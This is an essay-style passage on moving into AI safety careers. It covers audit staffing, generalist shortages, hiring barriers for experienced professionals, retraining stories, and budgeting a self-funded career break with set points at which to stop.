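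It is much less clear who will carry out the audits. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence in the safety of the most advanced models. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists yet. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but have not combined this with expertise in advanced AI. Specialist evaluation groups have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit. Both columnists help run an AI assurance company that stands to gain from a new profession, but their description of the gap is plausible.

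The audit's limited scope favours people with ordinary auditing skills. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest because it checks whether developers keep to their own frameworks, not whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are good enough. The paper expects the law to encourage auditing expertise to grow across the country. An experienced auditor could lead much of this work with support from technical colleagues, and one starting at the end of 2026 would have about a year to learn the subject before the first audits.

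Job postings do not yet show this demand. The three-year analysis ends in March 2026 and the eight-employer snapshot was taken in June, both before Illinois passed its law. The job board also has no label for audit or compliance work, and the revenue threshold means few companies will need an audit at first. It is reasonable for a lawyer or auditor to prepare for these jobs while keeping their present one, but not to resign expecting them to appear.

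### Are generalists the biggest gap?

In April 2026, the organisers of the Generator Residency, a new training programme, claimed more broadly that competent generalists are among the field's largest shortages and are harder to find than researchers. They had spoken to about 30 senior leaders over six months. They estimated that about seven programmes for non-research work would train around 300 people in 2026, while 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships.

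That imbalance is weak evidence by itself. The organisers also estimated that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred as generalists. That is a larger field than Gertler counted, but the ratio is similar to the one in training. If the field needs ten researchers for every generalist, it should train them in roughly those proportions. The postings support the claim better, since 57% did not ask for research skills, though many of those were for engineers and security staff.

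The organisers' most persuasive evidence is that, in their experience and that of organisations they know, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a generalist vacancy may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements are general competence, commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. These are anecdotes from people launching a programme to fix the problem, and the number who qualify depends on how much knowledge of AI safety an employer requires. An organisation that accepted a capable manager with a month's reading would have a much smaller shortage.

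Pay may also explain part of the shortage of applicants. BlueDot's employers were mostly organisations with fewer than 50 staff that cannot match the salaries of large technology companies. If a chief operating officer would have to take a large pay cut to join one, a higher salary might attract more applicants.

Not every employer sees operations hiring as a main problem. Another group of generalists, trying to enter the field themselves, held seven interviews with practitioners in 2026, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. One practitioner at a small research organisation no longer considered operations hiring one of its main problems after it filled a post through a personal recommendation. Another, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the roles they filled each year were close to operations. Both accounts can be right, because a small organisation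 needs only one good head of operations and stops noticing the shortage once it has found one.

Even employers who lack experienced staff may choose to train someone junior. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars, most of it held up because very few advisers can find and check projects. Yet foundations also often fill these jobs with people who have little professional experience, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. One grantmaker said that a committed young person with time to learn is usually a better hire than an experienced outsider, though this grantmaker had also started young.

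### The MBA and the former researcher

Chris Clay, who compiled the profiles of former fellows, blames the training system for much of the imbalance. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Many people now running organisations or working on policy therefore entered the field by proving themselves as researchers, and may be better at research than at their current work. Clay suggested that someone who narrowly fails to get a research fellowship could easily be among the best 1% at government work or advocacy. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the subject and rated most of these claims as only moderately certain.

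Clay's main example compares two applicants for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other took an MBA, managed staff at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the former researcher as more committed to the mission, even if the MBA graduate had donated to charity and started a local AI safety group.

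A commenter who has done a lot of hiring agreed that the former researcher would get the job, but because they could train a researcher to be an adequate manager, and had done so, but could not give the MBA enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at a charity, all of whom dropped out.

This argument is strong for jobs that involve deciding what researchers should work on. It is much weaker for a chief operating officer or a head of recruitment, who mostly has to understand why the research matters and what the organisation needs next. The comparison also assumes that an adequate manager is good enough, but an organisation doubling its staff in a year may need an excellent one, and the commenter did not claim to be able to train excellent managers.

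The same commenter also gave Clay some support. Four people had been hired despite looking less committed on paper than either applicant, and the commenter thought two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their applications had not understood what made them stand out. Employers know what success at MATS looks like, but may not know how impressive it is to have reorganised a hospital.

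New training programmes will not help the MBA in Clay's example much. The Generator Residency offered 15 to 30 places on an in-person programme of about three months, and its organisers mainly wanted to develop ambitious junior people. Part-time consulting fits an established career better. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations underuse it, though such work can be hard to find at first. Consulting lets an employer see an experienced outsider's work before offering a permanent job, and it gives the outsider a reference from someone in the field.

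## Why experienced applicants are turned away

Some experienced professionals who try to move into AI safety using their existing expertise spend a year or more applying without success, even though this looks like the quick route because they can already do most of the job. Meanwhile, employers complain that they can't find experienced people.

The fullest evidence comes from 25 new interviews by the generalists who had interviewed practitioners earlier in 2026 while trying to enter the field themselves. They spoke to 18 experienced professionals making a serious effort to join AI safety, and to 7 organisation leaders and people who work on finding talent. The 18 professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, and some for more than 30, in fields such as law, healthcare, government and technology. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they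 had ever made.

Most of the 18 got in touch because of the interviewers' first article, which described how hard it is for generalists to get in. People who had moved easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those who were still looking. Their study therefore helps identify what goes wrong, but it can't show how often it happens.

At least three of the professionals had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. Three won career transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven came to feel they could not keep up the effort. Five turned to building something of their own, and three more were considering it, so some people who gave up on applications still pursued AI safety.

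### Hundreds of applications for one job

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. According to the interviewers, employers initially spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate. At that pace, one person would need about six to 56 hours to get through 670 CVs. A hurried reader will probably judge unfamiliar kinds of careers least accurately.

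Another employer routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage. If each round filled one post, an applicant with a 1 in 20 chance each time would have at most a 40% chance of an offer after ten rounds. As with fellowships, the real chance is lower, because according to *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* (2026), the field is so insular that someone who fails with one employer is more likely to fail with the next.

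Twenty promising applicants per round is hard to reconcile with the Generator Residency's estimate of zero to five qualified people per generalist vacancy. The difference is probably because many applicants look better on paper than they are, or lack the knowledge of AI safety that the Residency's organisers considered necessary. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CV. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, in which candidates do some of the job before getting an offer. A candidate with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgement.

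The best evidence that some rejections are deserved is one organisation's account of its work trials, because employers learn more from watching people work than from reading their CVs. But it is only one account, and a short trial may favour people who already know how such organisations operate.

Hiring can also be slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, more than this person would have expected for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer had not seen their earlier work.

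Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious, and the interviewers heard of organisations that openly preferred an empty post to the wrong hire. Caution is reasonable because, as *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* points out, organisations mostly look for experienced people when the stakes are high, and a poor leader can ruin a small organisation quickly. But leaving a post empty also does harm, particularly for employers who think only a few years are left to make AI safe. A commenter who had worked in financial services wrote that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open.

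Each employer may be right to be cautious even if the field as a whole suffers. Applicants bear much of the loss. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, 1,996 of their 2,000 hours lead to no job.

### Records that employers cannot read

A track record is an advantage only if the employer can judge it. In the interviews, three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants didn't know which kinds of evidence counted. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested how familiar candidates were with the community, for example which events and programmes they had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary.

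One applicant with ten years in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Another, with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs, found that organisations could not think of a use for those skills. The organisations may have been right. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* warns that people from other fields sometimes misjudge what they have to offer, because specialised technical skills often transfer less well than knowing how to deal with people.

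Some employers may also hold mistaken ideas about other occupations. In a reply to the study, a public health worker with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in government, said that several people had described former officials as too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The worker objected that public health staff constantly tackle new problems without enough information or money. The remarks about former officials came up in general conversations and about particular projects, not in formal rejections, so it is unclear whether they kept anyone from being hired. If the view is common, it helps explain why employers struggle to find the policy experience they want.

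Interviewers also made mistakes. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess the work they were hiring for, and some of these interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI. One work test measured a different skill from the main one in the job description. Even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so a good applicant can fail several times through bad luck.

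Applicants often hear that they should write publicly to prove their worth. Ben West, who hires generalists, doubted this advice in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. West would rather see people clearly succeed at the work they want to be hired for, but admitted that success is particularly hard to show in generalist roles. An operations director, for example, can't easily show a stranger that an office ran well.

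Younger applicants have many of the same complaints. A 2023 survey covered 91 people looking for high-impact jobs, mainly at organisations aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and from which much of AI safety grew. About 70% were students, recent graduates or people with less than ten years of experience. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 89% expressed negative feelings. In follow-up interviews, people complained about opaque decisions and a lack of useful feedback. Experienced professionals face these problems too, but employers also find their careers harder to interpret, and they usually have more to lose while they wait.

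### Missing context

Some skilled applicants fail because they lack context or don't show that they have it, according to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* by gergo (2025), who writes a blog about building the field and had talked to dozens of experienced professionals at conferences. These professionals typically take an introductory course, decide to change career and apply for very competitive jobs. Employers reject them early, even for jobs junior to their old ones, and give no reason.

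One experienced applicant for chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder that later became Coefficient Giving, was rejected in the first round. They did not understand why until they attended an effective altruism conference shortly afterwards.

In gergo's account, context includes what each organisation does and how it expects its work to reduce risk. It also includes the field's main ideas and books, the people who shaped it, and its history, such as how the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX affected effective altruism. One commenter thought the list was too long, and gergo agreed to drop a name from it.

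David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, wanted applicants to have thought seriously about the risks and to accept that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, but did not mind whether they knew phrases such as "takeoff speed", the field's term for how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An employer who tests whether applicants know such phrases, rather than whether they understand the ideas, will reject people who could do the job.

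Context matters most in senior jobs, where gergo expects employers to prefer a less experienced insider to an outsider who may argue with them about which risks are most important. Juniors are easier to guide, so experienced outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage when they apply at the level they are used to.

In addition, gergo expects employers to assume that older people are harder to persuade. In the replies, Geoffrey Miller reported often meeting young people in effective altruism who were biased against older ones. Patrick Gruban of Successif, who had just turned 50, had not experienced this and found people receptive. These are only two people's experiences, and nobody has compared how employers treat equally qualified applicants of different ages.

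It is also hard to separate the effect of context from that of contacts. gergo guesses that employers fill 30 to 50% of paid jobs without an open application round. Another commenter, Conor Barnes, puts the figure at over 80% for senior jobs and around 20% for junior ones. If Barnes is right, an experienced professional who only answers advertisements is competing for less than a fifth of senior jobs. A conference provides both context and contacts, so either could explain why someone finds work after attending one.

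Still, some people who want to help misunderstand the field. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026) describes how a former Google employee offered laid-off technology workers a call about AI safety, and 27 people booked one. In the first 11 or so calls, many people needed an introduction to the whole subject. Those from trust and safety, the teams that deal with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, assumed AI safety was the same work applied to AI. If they had applied for jobs on that basis, employers would have had good reason to turn them down.

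Most of these callers had just come across the field, whereas most people in the interview study had spent hundreds of hours on it. A lack of context is a convincing explanation for a newcomer's early rejections, but less so for the rejection of someone who has taken the courses, attended the conferences and reached the final interview.

### How much context is enough

Estimates of how long it takes to learn enough range from days to years. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests the shortest time, a week's reading and a weekend workshop. The workshop would cover a wide range of risks and leave out the field's internal disagreements, so that participants go home wanting to join. That makes sense for attracting people, but a senior applicant would need to discuss those disagreements with an employer. The proposal also includes grants and introductions to advisers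 or co-founders after the workshop, so the weekend would only be the start of the move.

The Lateral Workshop, a three-day event planned for experienced professionals in Berkeley in September 2026, required applicants to already have a working knowledge of AI safety, for example from a BlueDot course. The organisers promised further support after the event.

The commenter who doubted the week-and-weekend proposal argued that people can pick up a shallow version of an unfamiliar outlook alone, but that most need sustained help to understand it from the inside. The commenter also warned against removing barriers without knowing their purpose, since some test commitment. The concern is reasonable because an organiser can't tell from a CV who will still care about AI safety in a year, but months of unpaid effort also test whether applicants have savings and free time.

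The two sides are partly talking about different things. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* distinguished context, the knowledge a job requires, from alignment, here meaning belief in the organisation's purpose. Someone can learn the main arguments about AI risk in a few weeks, but an employer may need longer to see whether they believe them. In the interviews held earlier in 2026, some practitioners put alignment first, because staff can learn context on the job. Others put competence first, because few people would accept the field's pay and uncertainty unless they cared. The interviewers suspected that employers sometimes mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment.

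Several of those practitioners thought a capable senior person could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned what was needed in weeks and made a large difference. This is encouraging, but the organisation had chosen the person carefully, and nobody counted similar hires that went badly. The practitioners disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without some background in research, while another thought the context would take only weeks to learn.

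For other jobs it takes longer. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view, gave the example of someone from venture capital who wants to make AI safety grants. Besides the main ideas and organisations, this person might need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies and what other funders support. Fieldbuilders need a similar overview, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that they can't get it from reading groups.

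Davidson (2026), an applicant with 18 years in engineering and product management, thinks generalists can start with broad, shallow knowledge, ask experts when necessary and learn the rest on the job. That is plausible for someone who coordinates research projects and can ask the researchers, but much less plausible for a grantmaker, whose job includes deciding which experts to believe. Davidson had also been studying AI safety for only a little over a month and had not yet tested the prediction in a job.

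How much context an applicant needs therefore depends mostly on who sets the priorities. An accountant or security engineer with a well-defined task may need a few weeks' study, while someone who decides which projects to fund or which risks to work on may need many months, much of it spent with people already in the field. An experienced professional could start sooner by taking a job with well-defined tasks and learning from colleagues, if an employer will hire them.

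### Learning a field and learning an occupation

Learning the context of AI safety takes much less time than learning a new occupation, even if it takes many months. A hospital finance director who wants to run an AI safety organisation's finances has to learn why the organisation exists, whom it works with and how its funders think. To become a machine learning researcher, the same person would have to learn programming, mathematics and experimental method as well as the context.

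People who retrain have a clearer path than those who rely on their existing expertise. Someone who wants to do research can take an introductory course, then a technical one, then a fellowship, and gain context, contacts and a recognised credential. The fellowships are extremely competitive, but applicants at least know what to apply for. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* describes the equivalent path for operations staff as a BlueDot course and then "get hired, somehow".

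Slow hiring could favour either route. In the model with a fixed deadline, retrained work had to be 1.5 times as valuable to break even with five years left. If finding a job adds a year to the existing-expertise route alone, the threshold falls to about 1.2, and retraining looks much better. If it adds a year to both routes, the threshold rises to 1.75, because the extra year takes up a larger share of the shorter working time left after retraining.

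Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The interview study had no comparison group of people who retrained, and people who retrain still have to find an employer. A frustrating search for an operations job is therefore not, by itself, a reason to learn machine learning.

The stage at which applicants are rejected can suggest why. gergo thinks people who keep reaching the later rounds will probably find a job eventually, and that those who never get that far may be missing context. An operations director who fails at the first stage every time could start by asking several people in similar jobs to read an application. If the director reaches the work trials but does badly, the problem may be the work itself, which more reading about AI risk is unlikely to fix.

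## First-person accounts of retraining and self-funded career breaks

Several people who left paid work to retrain for AI safety have published accounts of it. These show how one person's money, applications and morale changed from month to month, which admission rates and employer surveys cannot show. Most of the writers were software developers with a few years' experience, so they generally had less salary to give up and more time to recover from a failure than experienced professionals would.

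### Studying first and finding no job

Marius Hobbhahn asked in *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* (2022) why he knew of so few failures among effective altruists. One web developer replied that they had quit their job in 2017 to study machine learning. They roughly followed a curriculum Dario Amodei had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and checked the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. A year later, the developer had applied to OpenAI, the research organisation Ought and perhaps two others, and had no offers. By then they felt too burned out to interview even for ordinary machine learning jobs, and went back to web development.

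Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of preparation led to a job at OpenAI, but he already knew some machine learning and had a housemate to study with. The web developer later advised others to find people to study with, even if they learn well alone.

The year was also a weak test of the developer's ability. If each of four applications had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer would have been only 34%. The developer never applied for machine learning jobs outside AI safety, so it is unknown whether the year of study had made them employable there.

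Richard Möhn tried for four years to move into AI alignment and described the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, published in March 2020. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. In April 2016 he became a research student at the local university, where he ran experiments on interrupting systems that learn by trial and error. He spent much of that year looking for a job or internship in alignment. He then worked part time and wrote software to impress particular organisations, none of which hired him.

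Starting in 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded Möhn for a total of nine months. Möhn had set a budget of $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for gaps between grants. When the money ended, two charitable funds turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself while taking part, and he went back to software.

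Möhn thought he was stuck in a circle. He needed funding to have time for research, but he needed good results and people who believed in him to get funding. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest mistake had been chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that early projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, and that he might have done better with programming languages, which already interested him. All these explanations for how he got stuck are plausible, and although his careful account is good evidence of what happened, it can't settle which of them is right.

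One commenter suggested that most people would lose little by working as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two before joining a safety team. Möhn agreed and had considered spending three months preparing for such jobs. But the pandemic had just begun and he wanted a secure income, so he took a software job.

He seems to have returned to the field since. His profile on the forum LessWrong includes a later post on behalf of Ashgro, which does accounting, grant management and HR for AI safety projects. In 2020 he had described his strengths as software development, process and management. The field may have had more use for these skills than for the machine learning he had studied three times.

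### Retraining for policy or to start a company

A software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree from Oxford had been worried about AI since 2019 and was badly burned out from programming by early 2023. The developer thought that few people in policy understood machine learning and that researchers and policymakers often talked past each other. The developer looked up the careers of people doing interesting policy work and enrolled in a master's programme that many of them had taken.

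The degree itself went well. Scholarships, awarded partly for a research proposal about AI, paid for it. The developer helped teach statistics, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks. In the last summer, the developer did a government internship.

After graduating in October 2025, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including ones advertised only internally. They also looked up every organisation connected with the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, and applied to each one that had a vacancy. None of these applications led to an interview. A year after the internship ended, the developer was worn out and stopped applying.

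The developer had seen a need and assumed that jobs existed to meet it, but there were few in Canada, and cuts to public spending were foreseeable. An employer would also first have to agree that researchers and policymakers misunderstood each other, and the developer could make that case only in an interview. The developer had no good answer to a question on one application form about the area of AI governance in which the applicant had done the most impactful work. Employers in the 80,000 Hours survey wanted one to three years of policy work, which is more than a degree with a summer internship provides.

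Søren Elverlin began preparing to leave a comfortable software job in early 2021. He did not feel competent to do technical alignment research, so he started a company to build his skills and contribute in another way. The company planned to use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to automate office work for businesses, which would provide data for safety research in return. In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, Elverlin (2023) writes that he put in about $55,000 of his own money and drew no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, added $50,000.

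A large company paid Elverlin's business $1,300 a month for a preliminary project and seemed interested in a bigger one, but then its automation department started a rival project. Microsoft was planning to build language models into its office software, which would have made it hard for the business to turn a profit. Tests with GPT-4 also suggested that the failures Elverlin wanted to study came simply from GPT-3's limited ability. He closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months.

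In November 2021, Elverlin had put the chance of success at only 20%, but he also thought that finding customers was probably his weak point. His old job was writing software, while the new one also required selling it and handling a customer's internal politics. He had made selling harder by avoiding publicity for the company, because he did not want to speed up AI development. By the German measure of distance between occupations, a programmer who founds a company may move further than one who becomes a research engineer.

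A machine learning engineer who quit in late 2024 to build a platform for automating safety research had similar trouble. AI companies soon released tools that did much of the same work. The founder raised $125,000 but spent more than half of it on computing and contractors. At one stage the founder spent $5,000 a month of personal savings during grant rounds that took six months. A large funder finally turned the founder down in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience. By then the founder had split from two co-founders and was burned out.

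### Study that someone else paid for

Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane with three and a half years' experience, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 after completing half of an online machine learning course. Bailey asked the fund to support six months of study at 50, 75 or 100% of a contractor's pay. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutors and computing.

Bailey planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. Advice from people at AI laboratories spared Bailey a lot of unnecessary preparation. For example, Bailey had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before touching machine learning code, but needed far less. Bailey had also left time in the plan for a subject to choose later, and used it to study transformers, the design behind modern language models. Five months in, MATS offered Bailey a place on a two-month research programme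 in Berkeley.

The next year was much harder. At MATS, Bailey worked on mathematics, a weak point, instead of engineering, a strength, and got little done. Bailey then tried interpretability, applied to MATS again and gave up partway through the two-week trial project. By then Bailey had accepted six months' funding for another interpretability project. That project went better once Bailey's collaborator did the analysis and Bailey took over engineering tasks that the collaborator had no time for.

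In late 2023, about 18 months after the first grant, the UK government's AI taskforce hired Bailey to evaluate AI models. *About Jay Bailey* now says that Bailey has made the move into alignment. Retraining helped, since the job required knowledge of language models that Bailey had lacked in 2022. But the job also relied on software engineering, and Bailey made the most progress after giving up on becoming a mathematician. Grants and the MATS stipend covered roughly 14 of the 18 months, so these setbacks cost Bailey much less than they would have cost someone living on savings.

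Another software developer, with several years of senior experience, began the move into research engineering in 2022 and expected it to take about six months. The developer had some support from Open Philanthropy and a stipend for a machine learning course, but no stable income. That summer, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the developer emigrated. Reading slowly in English also made it harder to get through the long reading list. Looking back, the developer thought theory had taken up about 90% of the time and should have taken 60%.

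In 2023 the developer spent 453 hours, equal to 11 weeks of full-time work, on one project that began at AI Safety Camp. It led to a paper at a conference workshop, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended. The developer later spent a few hours on each of two applications to a UK government bounty scheme for tests of AI models. The scheme accepted both, and one earned a bounty after about three weeks' work. The developer considered this more valuable than having attended MATS and ARENA. More than two years after starting, the developer had a research record and had attended several programmes, but does not mention a permanent job.

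Some people learn fairly quickly that they want a different job from the one they are training for. In *deco's quick takes*, deco, a 36-year-old iPhone software engineer, describes losing a job and setting aside 12 months for a career change, living on severance pay and savings. On a short course in Oxford, deco was often the weaker partner in programming exercises, and afterwards slowed down to learn the basics properly. While applying for a three-month research programme, deco realised that they had little interest in writing papers and seeking funding, and decided to look at engineering jobs instead. Deco reached this decision in about two months, compared with four years for Möhn, who also concluded that he preferred software to research.

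The change suits others well. One experimental neuroscientist, who had worked towards a professorship for more than a decade, had worried about supporting a family. After a year of full-time technical safety research, the neuroscientist regretted not moving sooner. Like the biostatistician who already knows how to test ideas, a neuroscientist has less to learn than someone who has never done research.

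### What the failures have in common

Living far from other people in the field set Möhn back a lot. He rarely met alignment researchers in Kagoshima, missed the best summer schools and conferences, and could not move for family reasons. He wished he had found a patient mentor in 2016 who would talk to him every week. An experienced professional with a partner's career or children's schools to consider may also be unable to move.

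People who live far away can still succeed. Bailey began in Brisbane, but had tutors, then went to Berkeley and finally moved to London for the job. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* provides the clearest contrast. It describes a software engineer in France who expected the move to take years, but found work organising international policy events three months after leaving software. The engineer had volunteered for a French AI safety organisation, whose director recommended them for the post. Without that recommendation, the engineer would have ignored the advertisement, which asked for a student with experience of planning events.

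People who know that contacts matter may still look for them too late. *Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* describes someone who left Microsoft to work on AI or climate change without first talking to anyone who worked on AI. They had read widely but made real progress only after they started asking people for help. About a year after leaving, they began a three-month fellowship in AI policy. Talking to a few people before resigning might have saved them several months' pay.

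The writers disagree about when to apply for funding. Möhn thought he had started too early, while the web developer's first advice was to apply as soon as possible. The best time depends largely on how long an application takes. Möhn sometimes spent a week on one, which badly disrupted his research. The Long-Term Future Fund advised Bailey to spend an hour or two. Short applications are worth making early, even with poor odds, because they can bring in money or information before savings run low. Long ones make more sense once a person has some work to show.

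Some people burned out before they left their jobs, and others afterwards. The web developer and the founder of the automation platform became exhausted during their attempts, whereas the developer in Canada was already exhausted at the start. *Not knowing how this ends* is by a woman who was also exhausted when she left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 with nothing lined up. She could begin to think about a new direction only after some time to recover. Anyone who resigns in that state will probably need to spend part of the break resting, which leaves less time to study.

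Nearly everyone received encouragement, but it poorly predicted whether anyone would hire them. Doctoral students and government officials told the developer in Canada that they sounded extremely well qualified, and the web developer had discussed the plan with a careers adviser before starting. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is by a freelance web designer who heard from two advisory services and at a conference that the field needed such skills, but had no paid contract after six months of trying. The encouragement may all have been sincere, but people risk nothing by giving it, and someone who admires a plan often knows little about how many employers would pay for it. A grant, an interview or a recommendation to a particular employer is much better evidence, because someone has risked money, time or reputation on the candidate.

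### How much a collection of stories can show

Such accounts can show how an attempt fails. The Canadian case shows that a well-chosen degree, good marks and a government internship do not guarantee even one interview. Collecting more cases would not establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people tried.

Hobbhahn (2022) points out in *EA needs to understand its “failures” better* that people could estimate their chances by dividing past successes by past attempts. But many who fail leave quietly and stop coming to conferences, so those who remain overestimate the chances. One person who replied to his earlier question had failed several times and had been reluctant to say so, in case admitting it made another failure more likely. Another described burnout, unemployment and homelessness after trying to make recommendation systems safer, and was only beginning to feel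 ready to write about it. The worst outcomes may therefore take years to become public, if they ever do.

Selection can also make failure look too common. A question about failed projects attracts people whose projects failed. Someone who studied for four months and then got a good job may be too busy to write, or may think there is nothing to explain. Suppose 100 people try to retrain and 20 succeed. If half of the successes and a tenth of the failures write about it, readers will see ten accounts of success and eight of failure, and may conclude that 56% succeed. If a tenth of the successes and half of the failures write, readers will see two accounts of success and 40 of failure, and may conclude that 5% succeed.

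Tracking everyone who starts gives a more complete picture than first-person accounts do. In 2022, a staff member at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, reported that about one in five of its charities had closed within two years without much impact. No one keeps a similar record of people who leave their jobs to study machine learning. Fellowship placement rates are not a substitute, because they exclude people who never got in.

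### Savings and a date to stop

Since nobody knows the odds of success, a self-funded break should be affordable even if it fails. Someone with $60,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month, including health insurance and tax, can cover 15 months. If they reserve six months for finding a job in AI safety and another three for finding one in their old occupation, they have six months left to study.

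| Stage | Length | Cost | Savings left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time study | 6 months | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Search for a job in AI safety | 6 months | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Search for a job in the old occupation | 3 months | $12,000 | $0 |

Higher spending sharply reduces the time left for study. At $5,000 a month, three months remain, and at $6,000 only one. A family that spends $7,000 a month could not cover even the nine months of job hunting. Someone who needs two months to recover from burnout would have four months for study instead of six.

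Six months may also be too short for a job search, since one senior applicant spent eight months in a single hiring process. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is by someone who had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 they had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings and 21 applications, and they were still looking in March 2025.

Outside funding can lengthen a career break, but not everyone can rely on it. In 2023 a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher*, said the fund often paid people about 70% of their industry salary for six months to try alignment research, with more to follow if they did well. Another commenter calculated that the fund's entire annual budget of about $10 million would support only around 100 people at $100,000 each. A third, who was married with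 two children, found grants of six to twelve months far too insecure. The fund's terms may have changed since, and the bar for funding had probably already risen after FTX collapsed. *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* mentions that people who complete a BlueDot course can get access to stipends for career changes.

Some people cut their costs instead. One commenter recommended a residence in Blackpool, England, that charges supporters of effective altruism £30 a night including food, or about £900 a month. That is cheap for a single person who can leave home, but little help to someone with a mortgage and children at school.

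The budget gives two points at which to decide whether to go on, and it is best to fix them before resigning:

- After six months, with $36,000 left, stop studying full time. Go on to look for a job in AI safety only if an employer, funder or mentor in the field has committed something, such as an interview, a paid trial, a fellowship place or regular supervision. Otherwise start looking for work in the old occupation, with nine months' money in hand.
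- When savings fall to three months' spending, $12,000 in this example, apply for jobs in the old occupation, whatever else is in progress.

The second point depends on how much money is left rather than on a date, because plans often cost more than people expect. At $5,000 a month, a three-month reserve is $15,000, and savings would fall to that level after nine months instead of twelve. Applications have to begin well before the sixth month for the first point to be a fair test, since fellowships and employers can take months to reply.

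The web developer recommended a similar deadline, preferably under four to six months and certainly under twelve, unless the person had made progress "that someone is excited about". Excitement seems too weak a test, because the developer in the Canadian case had plenty of it. Even commitments can mislead. That developer won scholarships and an internship, but none came from an employer with a permanent job in AI policy to offer. Bailey's rule was better in this respect because it relied on decisions by people who hired and paid for such work. Bailey planned to leave the field after failing to get a job in it and being refused funding twice.

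People find it hardest to stop when a project is partly succeeding. In reply to Hobbhahn's question, Jonas Vollmer described a charity project he had helped run that raised $25 million from poker players. He thought its results were mediocre compared with what the same people could have achieved elsewhere, but he had not admitted this to himself, and his successor closed it. The founder of the automation platform suspected that small grants can do more harm than good by keeping people going without giving them enough to succeed. Someone on a career break could easily treat each encouraging email as a reason to continue for another month.

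A rule like this will stop some people who would have succeeded a little later, but going back to paid work doesn't have to mean giving up on AI safety. One programmer concluded around 2005 that he was not cut out for alignment research, kept reading about it, and began contributing in his spare time in 2017. Running out of money can leave a person with fewer options than stopping early, because someone who has to take the first job available has little energy left for anything else.

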